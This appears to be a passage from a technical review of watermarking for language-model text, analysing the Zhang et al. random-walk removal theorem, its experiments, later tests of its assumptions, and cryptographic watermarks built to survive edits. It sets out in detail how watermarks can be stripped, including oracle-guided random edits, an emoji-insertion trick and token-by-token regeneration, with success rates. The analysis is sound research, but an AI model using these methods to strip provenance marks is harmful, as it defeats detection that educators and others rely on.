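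The factor of one half comes from the choice of q_min, which is the median quality of the watermarked model's answers, or the lowest such median if there are several models and prompts. Up to half of the answers to a prompt may fall below q_min, and condition 3 does not cover the graphs that belong to them. A fuller version of the theorem replaces the median with any percentile v. The probability of success is then at least

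(1 − v/100) × (1 − ε_pos) × (1 − ε_dist) × (1 − δ)

Here ε_dist is the remaining distance from the stationary distribution, and δ is the probability that the quality oracle rejects too many changes for the walk to finish. With v = 5, ε_pos and ε_dist both at 1%, and a negligible δ, the attack succeeds at least 93% of the time. This guarantee requires condition 3 to hold for lower thresholds as well.

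### Why the walk loses the watermark

The attacker asks the quality oracle for the watermarked text's grade, q₀. The perturbation oracle then proposes a change, and the attacker keeps it if the new text's grade is at least q₀. Otherwise the attacker discards it and asks for another. The attacker stops after enough accepted changes.

Every text in the sequence has a grade of at least q₀, so the final text meets the quality requirement. The accepted changes form a random walk on the graph of texts with at least that grade. By condition 3, the distribution of the walk's position converges to a single stationary distribution, and after the mixing time the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most ε_dist.

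The stationary distribution depends on the prompt, the threshold and the perturbation oracle, but not on the key. A text drawn from it is therefore independent of the key, and the detector flags such a text with probability at most ε_pos. The distribution of the walk's end point is within ε_dist of the stationary distribution, so the detector flags the end point with probability at most ε_pos + ε_dist.

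Each assumption has its own place in the argument:

| Assumption | What it does in the proof | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality oracle | Keeps the walk among good texts | The final text may be worse than the original |
| ε_pert above zero | Limits the attempts per accepted change to about 1/ε_pert | The walk gets stuck |
| Irreducible graph | Lets the walk reach every good text | The walk stays in a region that the key may have selected |
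| Aperiodic graph | Lets the distribution settle | The walk's position keeps depending on the number of steps |
| Short mixing time | Makes the attack feasible | The watermark fades, but perhaps not within any realistic time |
| Low false positive rate | Ensures that a text unrelated to the key passes | The detector flags the final text, but also many human ones |

In the earlier toy example with 200 word slots, a quality oracle that rejects half the proposals would double the average number of attempts from nearly 1,200 to nearly 2,400. Real texts are harder because a word that fits one sentence may clash with the next.

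Conditions 1 to 3 guarantee that the walk eventually converges, but the theorem does not show that it converges quickly. The number of calls is proportional to the mixing time, which nobody has calculated for real text. Zhang and colleagues describe an "efficient attacker" in their informal summary, but the attacker is efficient only if the mixing time is short. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues later tested the assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) and reported slow mixing and unreliable quality judges. A particular watermark may still disappear long before the walk has mixed, because the detector measures only one feature of the text.

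### A gap in the proof

The threshold q₀ is the grade of a text that the watermarked model wrote with the key. If the key influences that grade, the result of the walk can depend on the key through q₀. The proof treats the stationary distribution as independent of the key, which is true for a fixed threshold but not necessarily for q₀.

An artificial scheme shows the problem. Suppose that quality has 100 levels, with ten times as many texts at each level as at the next one up. The key selects a level at random, the model writes only texts at that level, and the detector flags exactly the texts at that level. The detector flags any fixed text under 1% of the keys, so ε_pos is 1%. If all texts of at least the starting quality are equally likely in the long run, the walk ends at the starting level about 90% of the time, where the detector flags the result. The attack therefore succeeds about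 10% of the time, although according to the theorem it should succeed nearly 50% of the time.

This matters little in practice. If there are only m possible grades, the detector flags a text from the stationary distribution with probability at most m × ε_pos. With five letter grades and a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, that bound is 15 in 100,000. In the artificial scheme, an attacker could also evade detection by requiring a text slightly better than the original.

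The paper's attacker also stops after a fixed number of attempts instead of a fixed number of accepted changes. This gives extra weight to texts that are hard to change, so the walk approaches a slightly different stationary distribution from the one in the proof. That distribution does not depend on the key either, so the conclusion still holds.

### Prompts with few good answers

Some prompts, such as a set of equations with a single solution and a prescribed answer format, have only one good answer. The random walk then has no other good answer to move to. Zhang and colleagues reply that the developer could not have watermarked such an answer.

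Suppose the model always gives the one correct answer to the equations, whatever the key. If the detector flags that answer under most keys, its false positive rate is high, because a person who solves the equations writes the same answer. If the detector flags it under few keys, it misses most of the model's answers. The two error rates add up to at least 1, as they do for any two sources with a total variation distance of zero.

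The same reasoning gives a minimum number of good answers. If there are N good answers, an average of at most N × ε_pos count as watermarked per key. For a model to nearly always produce a good, watermarked answer, at least one must exist under nearly every key, so N must be at least about 1/ε_pos. The green-list threshold of 4 has a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, so the minimum is about 33,000 good answers. Sixteen independent choices between two equally good words would exceed this minimum, since they produce 65,536 texts.

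Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that the attacker's assumption should hold wherever watermarking is feasible. This is plausible but does not follow, because there can be many good answers that small changes do not connect. Suppose a story mentions its heroine's name thirty times. Changing the name in one place makes the story inconsistent, so the quality oracle rejects the change. Two versions with different names can therefore be equally good even though no series of small, acceptable changes leads from one to the other. A watermark hidden in the names would survive this walk, however long it ran.

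A perturbation oracle that makes larger changes can connect such texts. Zhang and colleagues mention a possible second phase that adjusts the rest of the text to fit each change. But an oracle that can rewrite long passages without lowering their quality can itself produce good text, so an attacker who has one may not need the watermarked model.

### An attacker weaker than the model

As Harel-Canada and colleagues point out, an attacker with a model as good as the watermarked one could ignore the watermarked text and write a new answer. The theorem is interesting only if the attacker cannot do that, so Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can send prompts to the watermarked model but has full access only to much weaker models.

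The proof's main argument is that judging a text is easier than writing it. The attacker can even use the watermarked model as the quality oracle by asking it to grade the texts. Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) explain in *Watermarking in the Sand* that the watermark does not interfere, because a yes-or-no answer or a single number leaves too little freedom of wording to carry one. The perturbation oracle can also be weak, since it only needs to produce an acceptable change some of the time.

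Simon, in *llm watermarking*, describes the attack as a way to turn a judge into a writer. A good judge combined with random changes can in effect produce new text, so offering one alongside only watermarked text is less safe than a company might think. Simon wonders whether the same process could start from random words and arrive at good prose. It would in an idealised setting, but he does not know whether it would with real judges and mostly harmful random changes. The attack on watermarks has the advantage of starting from good text.

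Zhang and colleagues say they have no proof that judging a text is easier than writing it. The claim is convincing for a short essay but less so for a long technical argument, where a judge that could not have written the text may miss a subtle error. If the attacker uses the watermarked model as the judge, the developer also sees the queries and might notice a user who submits hundreds of slightly different versions of one essay, a risk the theorem does not include.

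Edelman and colleagues expect better models to increase the attacker's advantage, because they provide better oracles without making watermarks easier to plant. However, better models also produce text that is harder to judge, so the attacker's judge has to improve too. The attack is unnecessary where a comparable model without a watermark is freely available, so the theorem matters most if every strong model has a watermark and only weaker ones do not.

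### The experiment of 2023

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The model received the first 20 tokens of a news article and continued it, usually for 200 tokens. They attacked three watermarks: Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green-list scheme; Unigram, a variant that Zhao and colleagues designed to withstand edits; and Kuditipudi and colleagues' EXP, which leaves the model's text distribution unchanged on average over the keys.

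T5-XL, an older open model, proposed the changes. A reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, judged the quality with help from GPT-3.5. GPT-4, which was not part of the attack, then compared the final texts with the originals.

| Watermark | Mean z-score before | Mean z-score after | GPT-4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.088 |
| Unigram | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.081 |
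| EXP | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.068 |

Zhang and colleagues aimed for a mean z-score below 1.645, the threshold for a 5% false positive rate. This is a demanding target, since the green-list detector usually flags only texts that score above 4.

The averages do not show how many texts evaded detection. After the attack on the green-list watermark, the mean p-value was 0.19, but a text with the mean z-score of 1.63 would have a p-value of only 0.05. The z-scores must have varied widely, with some texts still scoring well above the mean.

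In some runs, the attack also used the detector, which the theorem does not require. Zhang and colleagues checked the intermediate texts with it and stopped when the score fell below 1.645. An attacker without the key could not do this and would have to continue for longer to be safe.

The GPT-4 score counts +1 when GPT-4 strongly prefers the attacked text, −1 when it strongly prefers the original, and 0 otherwise. A score of −0.088 means strong preferences for the original were about 9 percentage points more common than strong preferences for the attacked text. Slight preferences count as 0, so the score would be 0 even if GPT-4 found every attacked text slightly worse.

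Zhang and colleagues also averaged this score only over successfully attacked texts. If the attack failed more often on texts that were hard to change without damage, the average leaves out the worst cases. They had also removed low-quality watermarked texts, such as very repetitive ones, before the attack. The scores are evidence that a successful attack often did little visible harm, but not that an attacker could remove the watermark from any given text with so little harm.

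In one example, the content changes noticeably, but GPT-4 rates every version as equal to the original. The original passage describes a football player who travelled to Indianapolis by bus. After ten accepted changes, he drives there from Iowa City, and a quotation attributed to him ends differently. The z-score fell from 7.3 to 4.6 after those ten changes and to 2.8 after fifteen. The model had invented the details, so the changes don't matter to someone who wants any believable sports story.

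A further test showed that the attacker, T5-XL, was weaker than the watermarked model, Llama 2. T5-XL wrote 40 continuations by itself, and GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama 2's text every time. The attack's results therefore depended on starting from Llama 2's text and filtering the changes.

An image version of the attack raised the mean p-values of two watermarks from below 0.0001 to 0.06 and 0.21. Zhang and colleagues call these results preliminary because the model that made the changes was not much weaker than the watermarked models.

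Barak acknowledges that the implementation was "not perfect", and Edelman and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept that was inefficient and not always reliable. As an example of an attacker who wants the highest quality, Zhang and colleagues describe a student who spends a week and hundreds of dollars on a single assignment. The systems are now several generations old, so the costs and scores are mainly of historical interest.

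### The hash-function thought experiment

Zhang and colleagues give another argument, without a random walk, that more capable models favour the attacker. Suppose a prompt has N good answers, and only a small share count as watermarked. The attacker adds a condition to the prompt that a hash of the answer, a number between 1 and 2^256, must be smaller than 2^256/N.

A good hash function spreads texts evenly over its range, so each good answer meets the condition with probability 1/N. On average, one of the N answers does. If the model finds that answer, it has no other to choose from and so cannot plant a watermark, just as with the equations that have only one solution.

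For large N, there is about a 37% chance that exactly one answer meets the condition, the same chance that none does, and otherwise more than one does. The attacker can try again with a different salt, a random string that changes every hash value. The attacker also doesn't know N at first and would have to search for it by making the condition stricter or looser. The idea comes from a 1985 theorem by Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani, who used random conditions to reduce problems with many solutions to problems with one.

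In November 2023, Zhang and colleagues noted that models could not evaluate even simple hash functions. A model that can run programs now can, since a few lines of code compute any standard hash exactly. But checking a text's hash is much easier than finding a text with a suitable one. There is no known way to tell from a cryptographic hash how to change a text to get a smaller value, so the model has to write good answers and test each one until it succeeds, which takes about N attempts on average.

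N is enormous for ordinary prompts. An answer with 100 independent choices between two equally good words has 2^100 versions, or about 10^30. At a billion attempts per second, the search would take about 40 trillion years.

The attacker does not need a unique answer. At a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, a watermark is reliable only if there are at least about 33,000 good answers, which is equivalent to about 15 two-way choices. A condition that used up 86 of the 100 choices would leave only 14, too few for a reliable watermark, but the attack would still take about 2^86 attempts.

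Trial and error has another problem if the drafts come from the watermarked model. The hash does not depend on the key, so a draft that meets the condition is as likely to carry the watermark as any other. The search only selects among watermarked texts, and if only one good answer meets the condition, that answer is almost certainly not among them, so the model fails to answer and the watermark remains intact.

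Zhang and colleagues allow the hash to be simple and non-cryptographic, which makes the search easier in principle. If the condition only concerns whether certain sums of the word choices are odd or even, a program can find a solution with ordinary algebra instead of trying every version. This requires a list of interchangeable words in which no choice affects the quality of another, and such lists are rare in real prose. Tool use has removed the obstacle that Zhang and colleagues named, which was evaluating the hash, but for an ordinary prompt and a good hash function the search is as infeasible as it was in 2023.

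## An experiment on the quality and perturbation oracles

The removal theorem assumes that the attacker can reliably judge quality and make random changes that soon lead away from the original text. Harel-Canada and colleagues at UCLA tested both assumptions with real models. They asked whether a random walk of such changes becomes independent of its starting text within a practical number of steps, whether language models judge quality well enough to guide the walk, and how often the attack removes a watermark without making the text worse.

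### Three watermarks and seven editors

The watermarked model was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model with 70 billion parameters. It answered 30 prompts for essays, news articles and stories of about 500 words. The prompts ranged from "Write a 500-word story" to requests that specified the characters, setting and plot. The model wrote three answers per prompt with each of three watermarks, for a total of 270 texts.

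The first watermark was the green list. The second, SIR, chooses the favoured tokens by the meaning of the preceding text instead of its exact wording. The third, Adaptive, also uses meaning, and mainly marks the text at points where several tokens were plausible. SIR and Adaptive were designed to survive paraphrasing.

Seven programs, called editors here, served as perturbation oracles:

| Editor | Change proposed at each step | Steps | Proposals the judge approved | Seconds per step |
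|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Replaces a random token | 1,000 | 80% | 0.1 |
| Unpredictable word | Replaces a token that was hard to predict | 1,000 | 82% | 0.3 |
| Span | Replaces six tokens in a row | 250 | 67% | 0.8 |
| Sentence | Rewrites one sentence | 150 | 74% | 0.9 |
| Document | Paraphrases several parts of the text | 100 | 36% | 213 |
| Document, one-step | Rewrites the whole text | 100 | 42% | 30 |
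| Document, two-step | Rewrites one sentence, then adjusts the rest to fit | 100 | 54% | 35 |

The span editor uses T5-XL, as Zhang and colleagues did. The document editor is DIPPER, which takes nearly six hours per text for a full run. The sentence editor and the last two use a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, so they are much weaker than the watermarked model. A full run with the sentence editor takes under three minutes, not counting the judge's time.

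### Whether the walk forgets where it started

Nobody can calculate the mixing time, because it depends on a matrix with a row for every possible text. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested a consequence of mixing instead. They took two answers to the same prompt, ran the walk from one of them, and asked a language model which answer the edited text came from. If the walk had mixed, the model would have done no better than chance.

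Each test covered about ten texts from the walk. The model received the two originals in both orders, and the test failed if its answers for any text contradicted each other. Llama-3.1-70B passed 4,502 of 4,555 tests. GPT-4o resolved 49 of the remaining 53, and o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, resolved the last four. Passing the failures to a stronger model is fair because a contradiction can be detected without knowing the right answer.

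A harder version used 500 steps of sentence rewriting and only the most detailed prompts, which made the two originals very similar. Llama-3.1-70B failed 13 of these 54 tests. GPT-4o failed three of those 13, and o3-mini again resolved those three.

These results are strong evidence that the walks had not mixed. If the walks from both originals had come within ε of the stationary distribution, their distributions would be at most 2ε apart in total variation, and no test could identify the original with accuracy above 1/2 + ε. An accuracy near 100% means that the two distributions hardly overlap, so at least one of them was at a total variation distance of about 0.5 or more from the stationary distribution.

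For single-word edits, the number of steps makes this result almost inevitable. The watermarked texts averaged about 650 words, so if each of 1,000 steps replaces one random word, about a fifth of the words are never replaced, which is enough to identify the original. The test doesn't show what a walk of 10,000 steps would do.

The sentence editor has a different problem, because a paraphrase keeps much of the content. A text of that length has perhaps 30 sentences, so each has about five chances of being rewritten in 150 steps. After 108 steps, GPT-4o could no longer identify the origin of one essay on space exploration, although the essay still described NASA's Artemis programme, the target year 2024 and the possible use of helium-3 as fuel, as one of the originals did. Harel-Canada and colleagues remark that a person would find this case trivial.

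A watermark can still disappear before the walk has mixed. The sentence editor removed one of the three watermarks from 75% of texts and another from 57%, even though the origin of every walk remained identifiable.

### How well the judges agreed with people

To test the quality judges, Harel-Canada and colleagues took 100 varied prompts from a public collection of chatbot comparisons, generated watermarked answers and edited each up to 20 times. Several of the researchers then compared the originals with the versions after 1, 10 and 20 edits, without knowing which was which. In 795 comparisons, they preferred the original 441 times and the edited text 13 times, and saw no difference in quality 341 times. They counted quality as "preserved" when they preferred the edited text or saw no difference.

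The test set had 239 comparisons, 104 with preserved quality and 135 with degraded quality. The table shows some of the judges. Precision is the share of a judge's approvals that were right, and the F1 score accounts for both wrong approvals and wrong rejections.

| Judge | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the other 556 comparisons | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, shown a list of the changes | 71.7% | 70.9% |
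| InternLM, a reward model | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, asked which text it prefers | 50.0% | 37.1% |
| Skywork, a reward model | 43.5% | 26.4% |

The abstract reports the best result as "77% accuracy", although 77.4% is an F1 score. The precision and F1 score together imply that this judge was right about 185 of the 239 texts, so its accuracy was also 77%. The judge approved 26 of the 135 degraded texts.

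InternLM's results imply that it approved 35 of the degraded texts and rejected 37 of the 104 preserved ones. Skywork's results exactly match those of a judge that approves every text, even though it scored 94.3 on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. The problem may be the threshold used to turn its reward scores into verdicts.

Zhang and colleagues argued that a model able to write good text should also be able to check it. Llama-3.1-70B wrote good text, but how well it judged text depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest that checking may even be harder than writing for language models, because training rewards plausible text and uses mostly finished texts, without the drafts and corrections that would show what makes a text better or worse. This is a conjecture, since the experiment did not measure writing and judging on a common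 scale.

The results are compatible with a weaker form of the heuristic. A judge that can tell an A essay from a C essay may not notice that one of two nearly identical essays is slightly worse. The random walk needs this finer judgement because each step changes the text very little.

The results also weaken the evidence from 2023 that the attack did little harm to text quality. Zhang and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes missed repetition, capitalisation errors and irrelevant phrases. Their GPT-4 scores may also be unreliable, since the best GPT-4 Turbo judge in the later tests had an F1 score of only 67.6%.

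All these judges date from early 2025 or earlier, so their error rates may not apply to current models. Harel-Canada and colleagues accept that cheap reasoning models could become accurate enough to sustain the attack.

### How undetected damage builds up

Harel-Canada and colleagues estimate that a judge whose approvals are right 70.9% of the time has a 96% chance of approving at least one degraded text in ten steps, because 0.709^10 is about 0.03. They use the judge's F1 score here instead of its precision, but the precision, 71.7%, gives nearly the same result. A bigger problem is that precision depends on the editor as well as the judge, because more of the same judge's approvals will be right if fewer of the proposed edits are harmful.

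The share of harmful edits that the judge accepts is a better starting point. Suppose half of an editor's proposals are harmful and the judge accepts 2% of those. In 400 steps, the editor proposes about 200 harmful edits, and the judge accepts four of them on average. This average requires only that the 2% rate holds throughout the walk.

If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that no harmful edit gets through is 0.98^200, or 1.8%. Raising that chance to 90% would require a judge that accepts at most one harmful edit in about 1,900. The errors may not be independent, though. A judge that always misses contradictions between distant paragraphs, for example, will make no errors in some walks and many in others.

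InternLM approved 26% of the degraded texts in the test. At that rate, it would approve 52 of the 200 harmful edits. This estimate is rough because many of the test texts contained ten or twenty edits, and the rate for single edits may be different. Later edits can also overwrite earlier damage. And because InternLM's approval depends on a text's score relative to the original, damage that lowers the score cannot build up without limit.

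Harel-Canada and colleagues also measured the accumulated damage directly, by having people assess texts after 150 steps of sentence rewriting. Quality was preserved in 47.8% of texts when InternLM guided the rewriting, but in only 40.0% when a fine-tuned Llama judge did, even though the Llama judge had the higher F1 score in the earlier test (76.9%). That test stopped at 20 edits, so it didn't predict performance on longer walks well. The researchers chose InternLM for the main attack.

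### How often the attack succeeded

The main attack paired each of the three watermarks with each of the seven editors, for 21 pairs in total. A watermark counted as removed if the final detection score was less than two standard deviations above the average for unwatermarked text. Ten volunteers compared 289 successfully attacked texts, up to 20 per pair, with their originals and judged 117 (40.5%) to be at least as good as the original.

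For each pair, Harel-Canada and colleagues multiplied the removal rate by the share of reviewed texts that had kept their quality. The average over the 21 pairs was 26.1% before this adjustment and 10.5% after it. The table averages the same results over the three watermarks:

| Editor | Watermark removed | Removed with quality preserved | Reviewed texts at least as good as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
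| Word | 26.0% | 2.3% | 5 of 40 |
| Unpredictable word | 9.4% | 0% | 0 of 21 |
| Span | 23.8% | 11.2% | 21 of 42 |
| Sentence | 50.1% | 25.3% | 28 of 60 |
| Document | 45.3% | 16.6% | 22 of 60 |
| Document, one-step | 7.9% | 6.1% | 20 of 28 |
| Document, two-step | 20.5% | 11.8% | 21 of 38 |

The overall average of 10.5% understates what a sensible attacker could achieve, because it weights word replacement and sentence rewriting equally. With the sentence editor alone, the average is 25.3%. Against one watermark, this editor removed the signal from 74.7% of texts, and 13 of the 20 reviewed texts kept their quality, which gives an adjusted rate of 48.6%. With only 20 reviews, the true rate could be between about 30% and 63%.

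The removal rate also depends on the detector's threshold. A threshold two standard deviations above the average gives a false positive rate of about 2.3%, which is far too high for accusing students. For one watermark, this threshold was a score of 1.27, and the seven editors lowered the average score from 5.3 to between 0.5 and 3.3. The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether this watermark was SIR or the green list. If it was the green list, all seven averages were below the usual threshold of 4, and many more texts would have escaped detection at that threshold.

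On average, the watermark fell below the threshold at some point in 36.4% of attacks, but it sometimes returned later. Only an attacker who could run the detector would know to stop while the watermark was below the threshold.

Human reviewers may prefer one of two equally good texts, so some of the 172 texts counted as degraded may have been as good as their originals. The Adaptive watermark also damaged some texts before any attack. One had more than 250 grammatical errors, mostly capital letters in the middle of words. An edited version of such a text can easily be better than the original.

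The theorem still holds, because it covers only attackers whose tools meet its conditions. In the experiment, the editors did not mix within the numbers of steps tested, and the judges did not reliably preserve quality. This does not show that every affordable combination of editor and judge would fail. For instance, a student who reads the final essay herself can judge its quality better than any model in the test, though she still could not tell whether the watermark was gone.

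### How much quality the attacker insists on

Harel-Canada and colleagues restate the theorem as a trade-off between quality and the attack's chance of success. In their version, an attacker who aims for the median quality of the model's answers succeeds at most about half the time, and one who aims lower can succeed more often. This is a loose reading, because the percentile in the theorem only determines how many starting texts the guarantee covers, and the attacker never accepts a text worse than the original.

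In practice, though, there was a trade-off between removing the watermark and preserving quality. Word replacement removed the watermark from 26.0% of texts but ruined most of those that people reviewed. Rewriting the whole text in one step usually preserved quality but removed the watermark from only 7.9% of texts.

A stricter quality threshold can also make some good texts unreachable from others, as in the earlier example of the heroine's name. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that small edits could hardly turn *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* without producing muddled mixtures of the two along the way. They suggest allowing temporary drops in quality or making larger changes, as their two-step document editor does. The judge approved more of that editor's proposals than of the other document editors', but its adjusted success rate was only 11.8%.

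The main attack used a lenient standard, under which InternLM approved a text if its score stayed within 0.46 of the original's. Over the 21 pairs, the average score fell from 0.35 to 0.03, a drop within the allowed limit. InternLM's scores therefore reflected some of the damage that people noticed, but the attack allowed it. A stricter limit would have prevented some of this damage, though it would also have blocked more edits and slowed the walk.

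Edelman and colleagues predicted in 2023 that better judges and rules for stopping early would reduce the damage. A better judge alone would not make the walk mix faster, however. Larger edits move the walk further at each step, but the judge approved only 36% to 54% of the document editors' proposals, compared with 67% to 82% of smaller edits.

### Judging computer code

For computer code, *Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that a universal quality oracle cannot exist. Such an oracle would have to decide whether any given program does what a prompt asks, which is closely related to the halting problem of deciding whether a program will ever stop running. No algorithm can solve the halting problem for all programs. Even a judge for ordinary cases would take a lot of resources, because it would have to write its own tests from the task description, without a reference program known to be correct.

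This rules out a perfect judge for every program, but an attacker only has to judge variants of one program. She can also limit herself to changes known to preserve a program's behaviour, such as renaming variables consistently, and then she needs no judge of whether it still works. But these changes may reach only a small part of the set of good programs, and a watermark in the choice of algorithm would survive them.

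## Watermarks with proven robustness, and where it ends

The attacker in the removal theorem can change a text as often as she likes. Some watermarks provably survive an attacker who changes only a limited part of the text. How much editing they withstand depends on the kind of edits and on how much random choice went into generating the text.

### How edits dilute a watermark

In the earlier green-list example, 140 of 200 tokens were green, 40 more than expected, and z was 5.66. Suppose random edits halve this excess, leaving 120 green tokens. The standard deviation is still 7.07, so z falls to 2.83, below the detection threshold of 4.

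More text makes up for the loss. If the edits are equally dense throughout, the excess grows in proportion to text length, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length. A text of 400 tokens reaches a z of 4 again, and one of 800 tokens restores the original 5.66. In general, if a share s of the excess survives, the detector needs 1/s² times as much text for the same z.

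A token's colour depends on the token before it, so replacing either one removes the signal at that point. Replacing 29% of tokens at random halves the excess, because 0.71² is about 0.5. Replacing 68% leaves a tenth of it, so the detector needs 20,000 tokens instead of 200. If a paraphraser removes all of the excess, the detector can't find the watermark in a text of any length.

### Watermarks that only the key holder can see

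The green list also biases the model's output in a way that outsiders can discover. Sadasivan and colleagues did so by estimating the lists from a model's answers. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) describes a watermark without this visible bias.

In their definition of undetectability, a tester without the key can send prompts to two models, choosing each prompt after seeing the earlier answers. The first model is the original, and the second is either another copy of it or the watermarked version. The watermark is undetectable if no tester with a feasible amount of computing time can identify the second model noticeably more reliably than by guessing. No feasible benchmark run without the key can then show a loss of quality, because a tester could use that benchmark to tell the models apart.

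The scheme encodes each token as bits, about 17 per token for GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, and the model generates these bits one at a time. For each bit, the program uses the key to compute a number u that looks like a random draw between 0 and 1. If the model assigns probability p to a 1, the program writes 1 when u is at most p and 0 otherwise. It therefore writes 1 with probability p, as the unwatermarked model would.

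The detector uses the key to compute the same numbers and gives each bit a score:

ln(1/u) if the bit is 1, and ln(1/(1 − u)) if the bit is 0

In text that has nothing to do with the key, the scores average 1, with a standard deviation of 1. In watermarked text, a 1 appears only where u is small enough and a 0 only where u is large enough, so the scores are higher. Their average is 1 + H, where H is the entropy of the bit in nats:

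H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The detector doesn't use p, so it needs neither the prompt nor the model. If p is 0.5 for every bit, H is 0.69, and the expected total is five standard deviations above that of ordinary text after about 52 bits. If p is 0.99, H is only 0.056, and reaching the same gap takes about 8,000 bits.

If a program used the same numbers for every answer, its answers would tend to start with the same words, which would reveal the watermark. Christ and colleagues avoid this by having the program choose the opening of each answer with true randomness. Once the opening is so improbable that it will practically never occur again, the program feeds it and the key into a pseudorandom function, which produces the numbers for the rest. The detector tries each possible opening of the text until one gives an unusually high score. A variant restarts this process throughout the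 answer, so a sufficiently random excerpt is enough for detection.

The protection is only computational. Christ and colleagues prove that a tester with unlimited time can detect any useful watermark by collecting a moderate number of answers and trying every possible key. As with the pseudorandom generator, a good test exists, but it would take too long to run without the key.

### Why the output needs entropy

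If a model always gives the same answer to a prompt, any watermark would have to change that answer, and the tester would notice. Christ and colleagues measure how much a text can be watermarked by its empirical entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model would write it. A text with a probability of 1 in 1,024, for example, has 10 bits. Their scheme guarantees detection once this entropy exceeds an amount proportional to λ√L, where L is the length of the text in bits and λ is the security parameter, which determines how hard the scheme is to break.

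Every undetectable watermarking scheme needs the model's answers to have some minimum entropy. Ten bits of entropy is equivalent to 1,024 equally likely answers, so a tester can repeat the prompt many times and look for the watermark by comparing how often each answer appears. With 100 bits, the equivalent is about 10^30 answers, far too many for this test.

An undetectable watermark's guarantee has to refer to the entropy of the particular text, because high average entropy doesn't ensure that most answers can be marked. Christ and colleagues describe a model that usually returns an empty answer and occasionally a very long random string. If the answer is empty 99% of the time, an undetectable watermark can mark only about 1% of the answers, however high the average entropy is.

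### Removal one token at a time

This first scheme needs a continuous stretch of unedited text with enough entropy. An attacker can break up every such stretch by asking the model to put an emoji between every two words and then deleting the emojis. The program computed its numbers from the text with emojis, so the detector cannot recompute them once the emojis are gone.

Christ and colleagues also prove that an attacker can remove any undetectable watermark if she can specify how the model's answer begins. She builds the text one token at a time, each time requesting an answer that begins with the tokens she already has and keeping only the next one. A tester could measure the distribution of a single next token by repeating the same request, so an undetectable watermark must leave that distribution almost unchanged. The assembled text therefore has nearly the same distribution as unwatermarked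 text, and the detector doesn't flag it.

Unlike Zhang and colleagues' attack, this one requires no judge of quality, but it takes one request per token, and each request contains the whole text so far. Christ and colleagues estimated that at GPT-4's 2023 prices, an 8,000-token answer would cost $960 instead of $0.48. The extra cost grows with the square of the length, so an 800-token answer would have cost about $10. A developer could block the attack by not letting users specify the start of an answer, though users might get the same effect by asking in the prompt for an answer that starts that way.

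### Pseudorandom codes

Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, made undetectable watermarks robust to edits spread over the whole text. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recognise it after some symbols have changed. This redundancy could reveal a watermark. The codewords of a pseudorandom code look like random bits to anyone without the key, but the key holder can recognise even a damaged codeword.

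In the main construction, the key is a secret list of parity checks. Each check covers a few positions in a string, and the string passes if the bits at those positions add up to an even number. A random string passes about half of the checks, while a codeword passes nearly all of them, failing a few because the program deliberately adds a little noise to hide the pattern.

If an editor flips each bit with probability p, a check on t positions still holds with probability

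1/2 + (1 − 2p)^t / 2

The table shows the result for checks on five positions, ignoring the added noise. The last column gives the number of checks needed for the expected excess over one half to reach five standard deviations.

| Share of bits flipped | Checks that still hold | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.4% | about 230 |
| 20% | 53.9% | about 4,100 |
| 30% | 50.5% | about 240,000 |
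| 40% | 50.02% | about 240 million |

The code can tolerate any fixed share of errors below one half, but the required length grows rapidly as the share approaches one half, because a codeword must have at least as many bits as it has independent checks. Five positions would also be too few for security, since an outsider could search through all sets of five. Christ and Gunn let the number of positions grow slowly with the length of the codeword.

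The program puts a codeword into text by using the codeword's bits in place of the random bits that the model would otherwise use to choose its output. If the model considers 0 and 1 equally likely, the output bit equals the codeword bit. If the model gives a 1 the probability 0.9, the program always writes 1 when the codeword bit is 1, and writes 1 with probability 0.8 when it is 0. The overall probability of a 1 is still 0.9, but the output disagrees with the codeword 40% of the time. In predictable text, most of the errors that the code can tolerate are therefore present before anyone edits it.

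The proof that the codewords look random assumes that certain problems about noisy linear equations are hard, chiefly learning parity with noise. Cryptographers have long studied this problem, but a particular choice of code length and noise can still be weak. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes three attacks that challenge both the undetectability and the robustness of codes of this type.

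### Which edits the proofs cover

The code has a stronger robustness guarantee than the text watermark. The code's guarantee holds even if an adversary without the key chooses which bits of a codeword to flip, as long as the fraction she flips stays below a fixed limit, which is less than one half. For watermarked text, Christ and Gunn prove robustness only if the flips are random and independent.

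Deletions are harder because every later bit moves to a new position. Christ and Gunn store each bit of a codeword as the majority of a long block of random-looking bits. If someone deletes bits at random throughout the text, the detector can cut what remains into equal blocks, and most of the bits will still be in the right block. In a block of 10,000 random bits, the majority typically leads by around 100, and part of that lead remains after the deletions. The method needs a much longer text. This version also withstands the emoji attack when the model inserts the emojis at random places.

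Neither result covers insertions. In 2024, Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra extended the approach to edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions together. Their guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the edits, but it requires a vocabulary that is large relative to the level of security.

| Scheme | Edits covered | Condition on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Christ and colleagues | Any edits that leave one stretch untouched | That stretch has enough entropy |
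| Christ and Gunn, substitutions | Random bit flips at a fixed rate below 50%, and cropping | Enough entropy remains |
| Christ and Gunn, deletions | The same, plus random deletions at any fixed rate below 100% | Also few repeated words |
| Golowich and Moitra | A limited share of insertions, deletions and substitutions | Enough entropy, large vocabulary |

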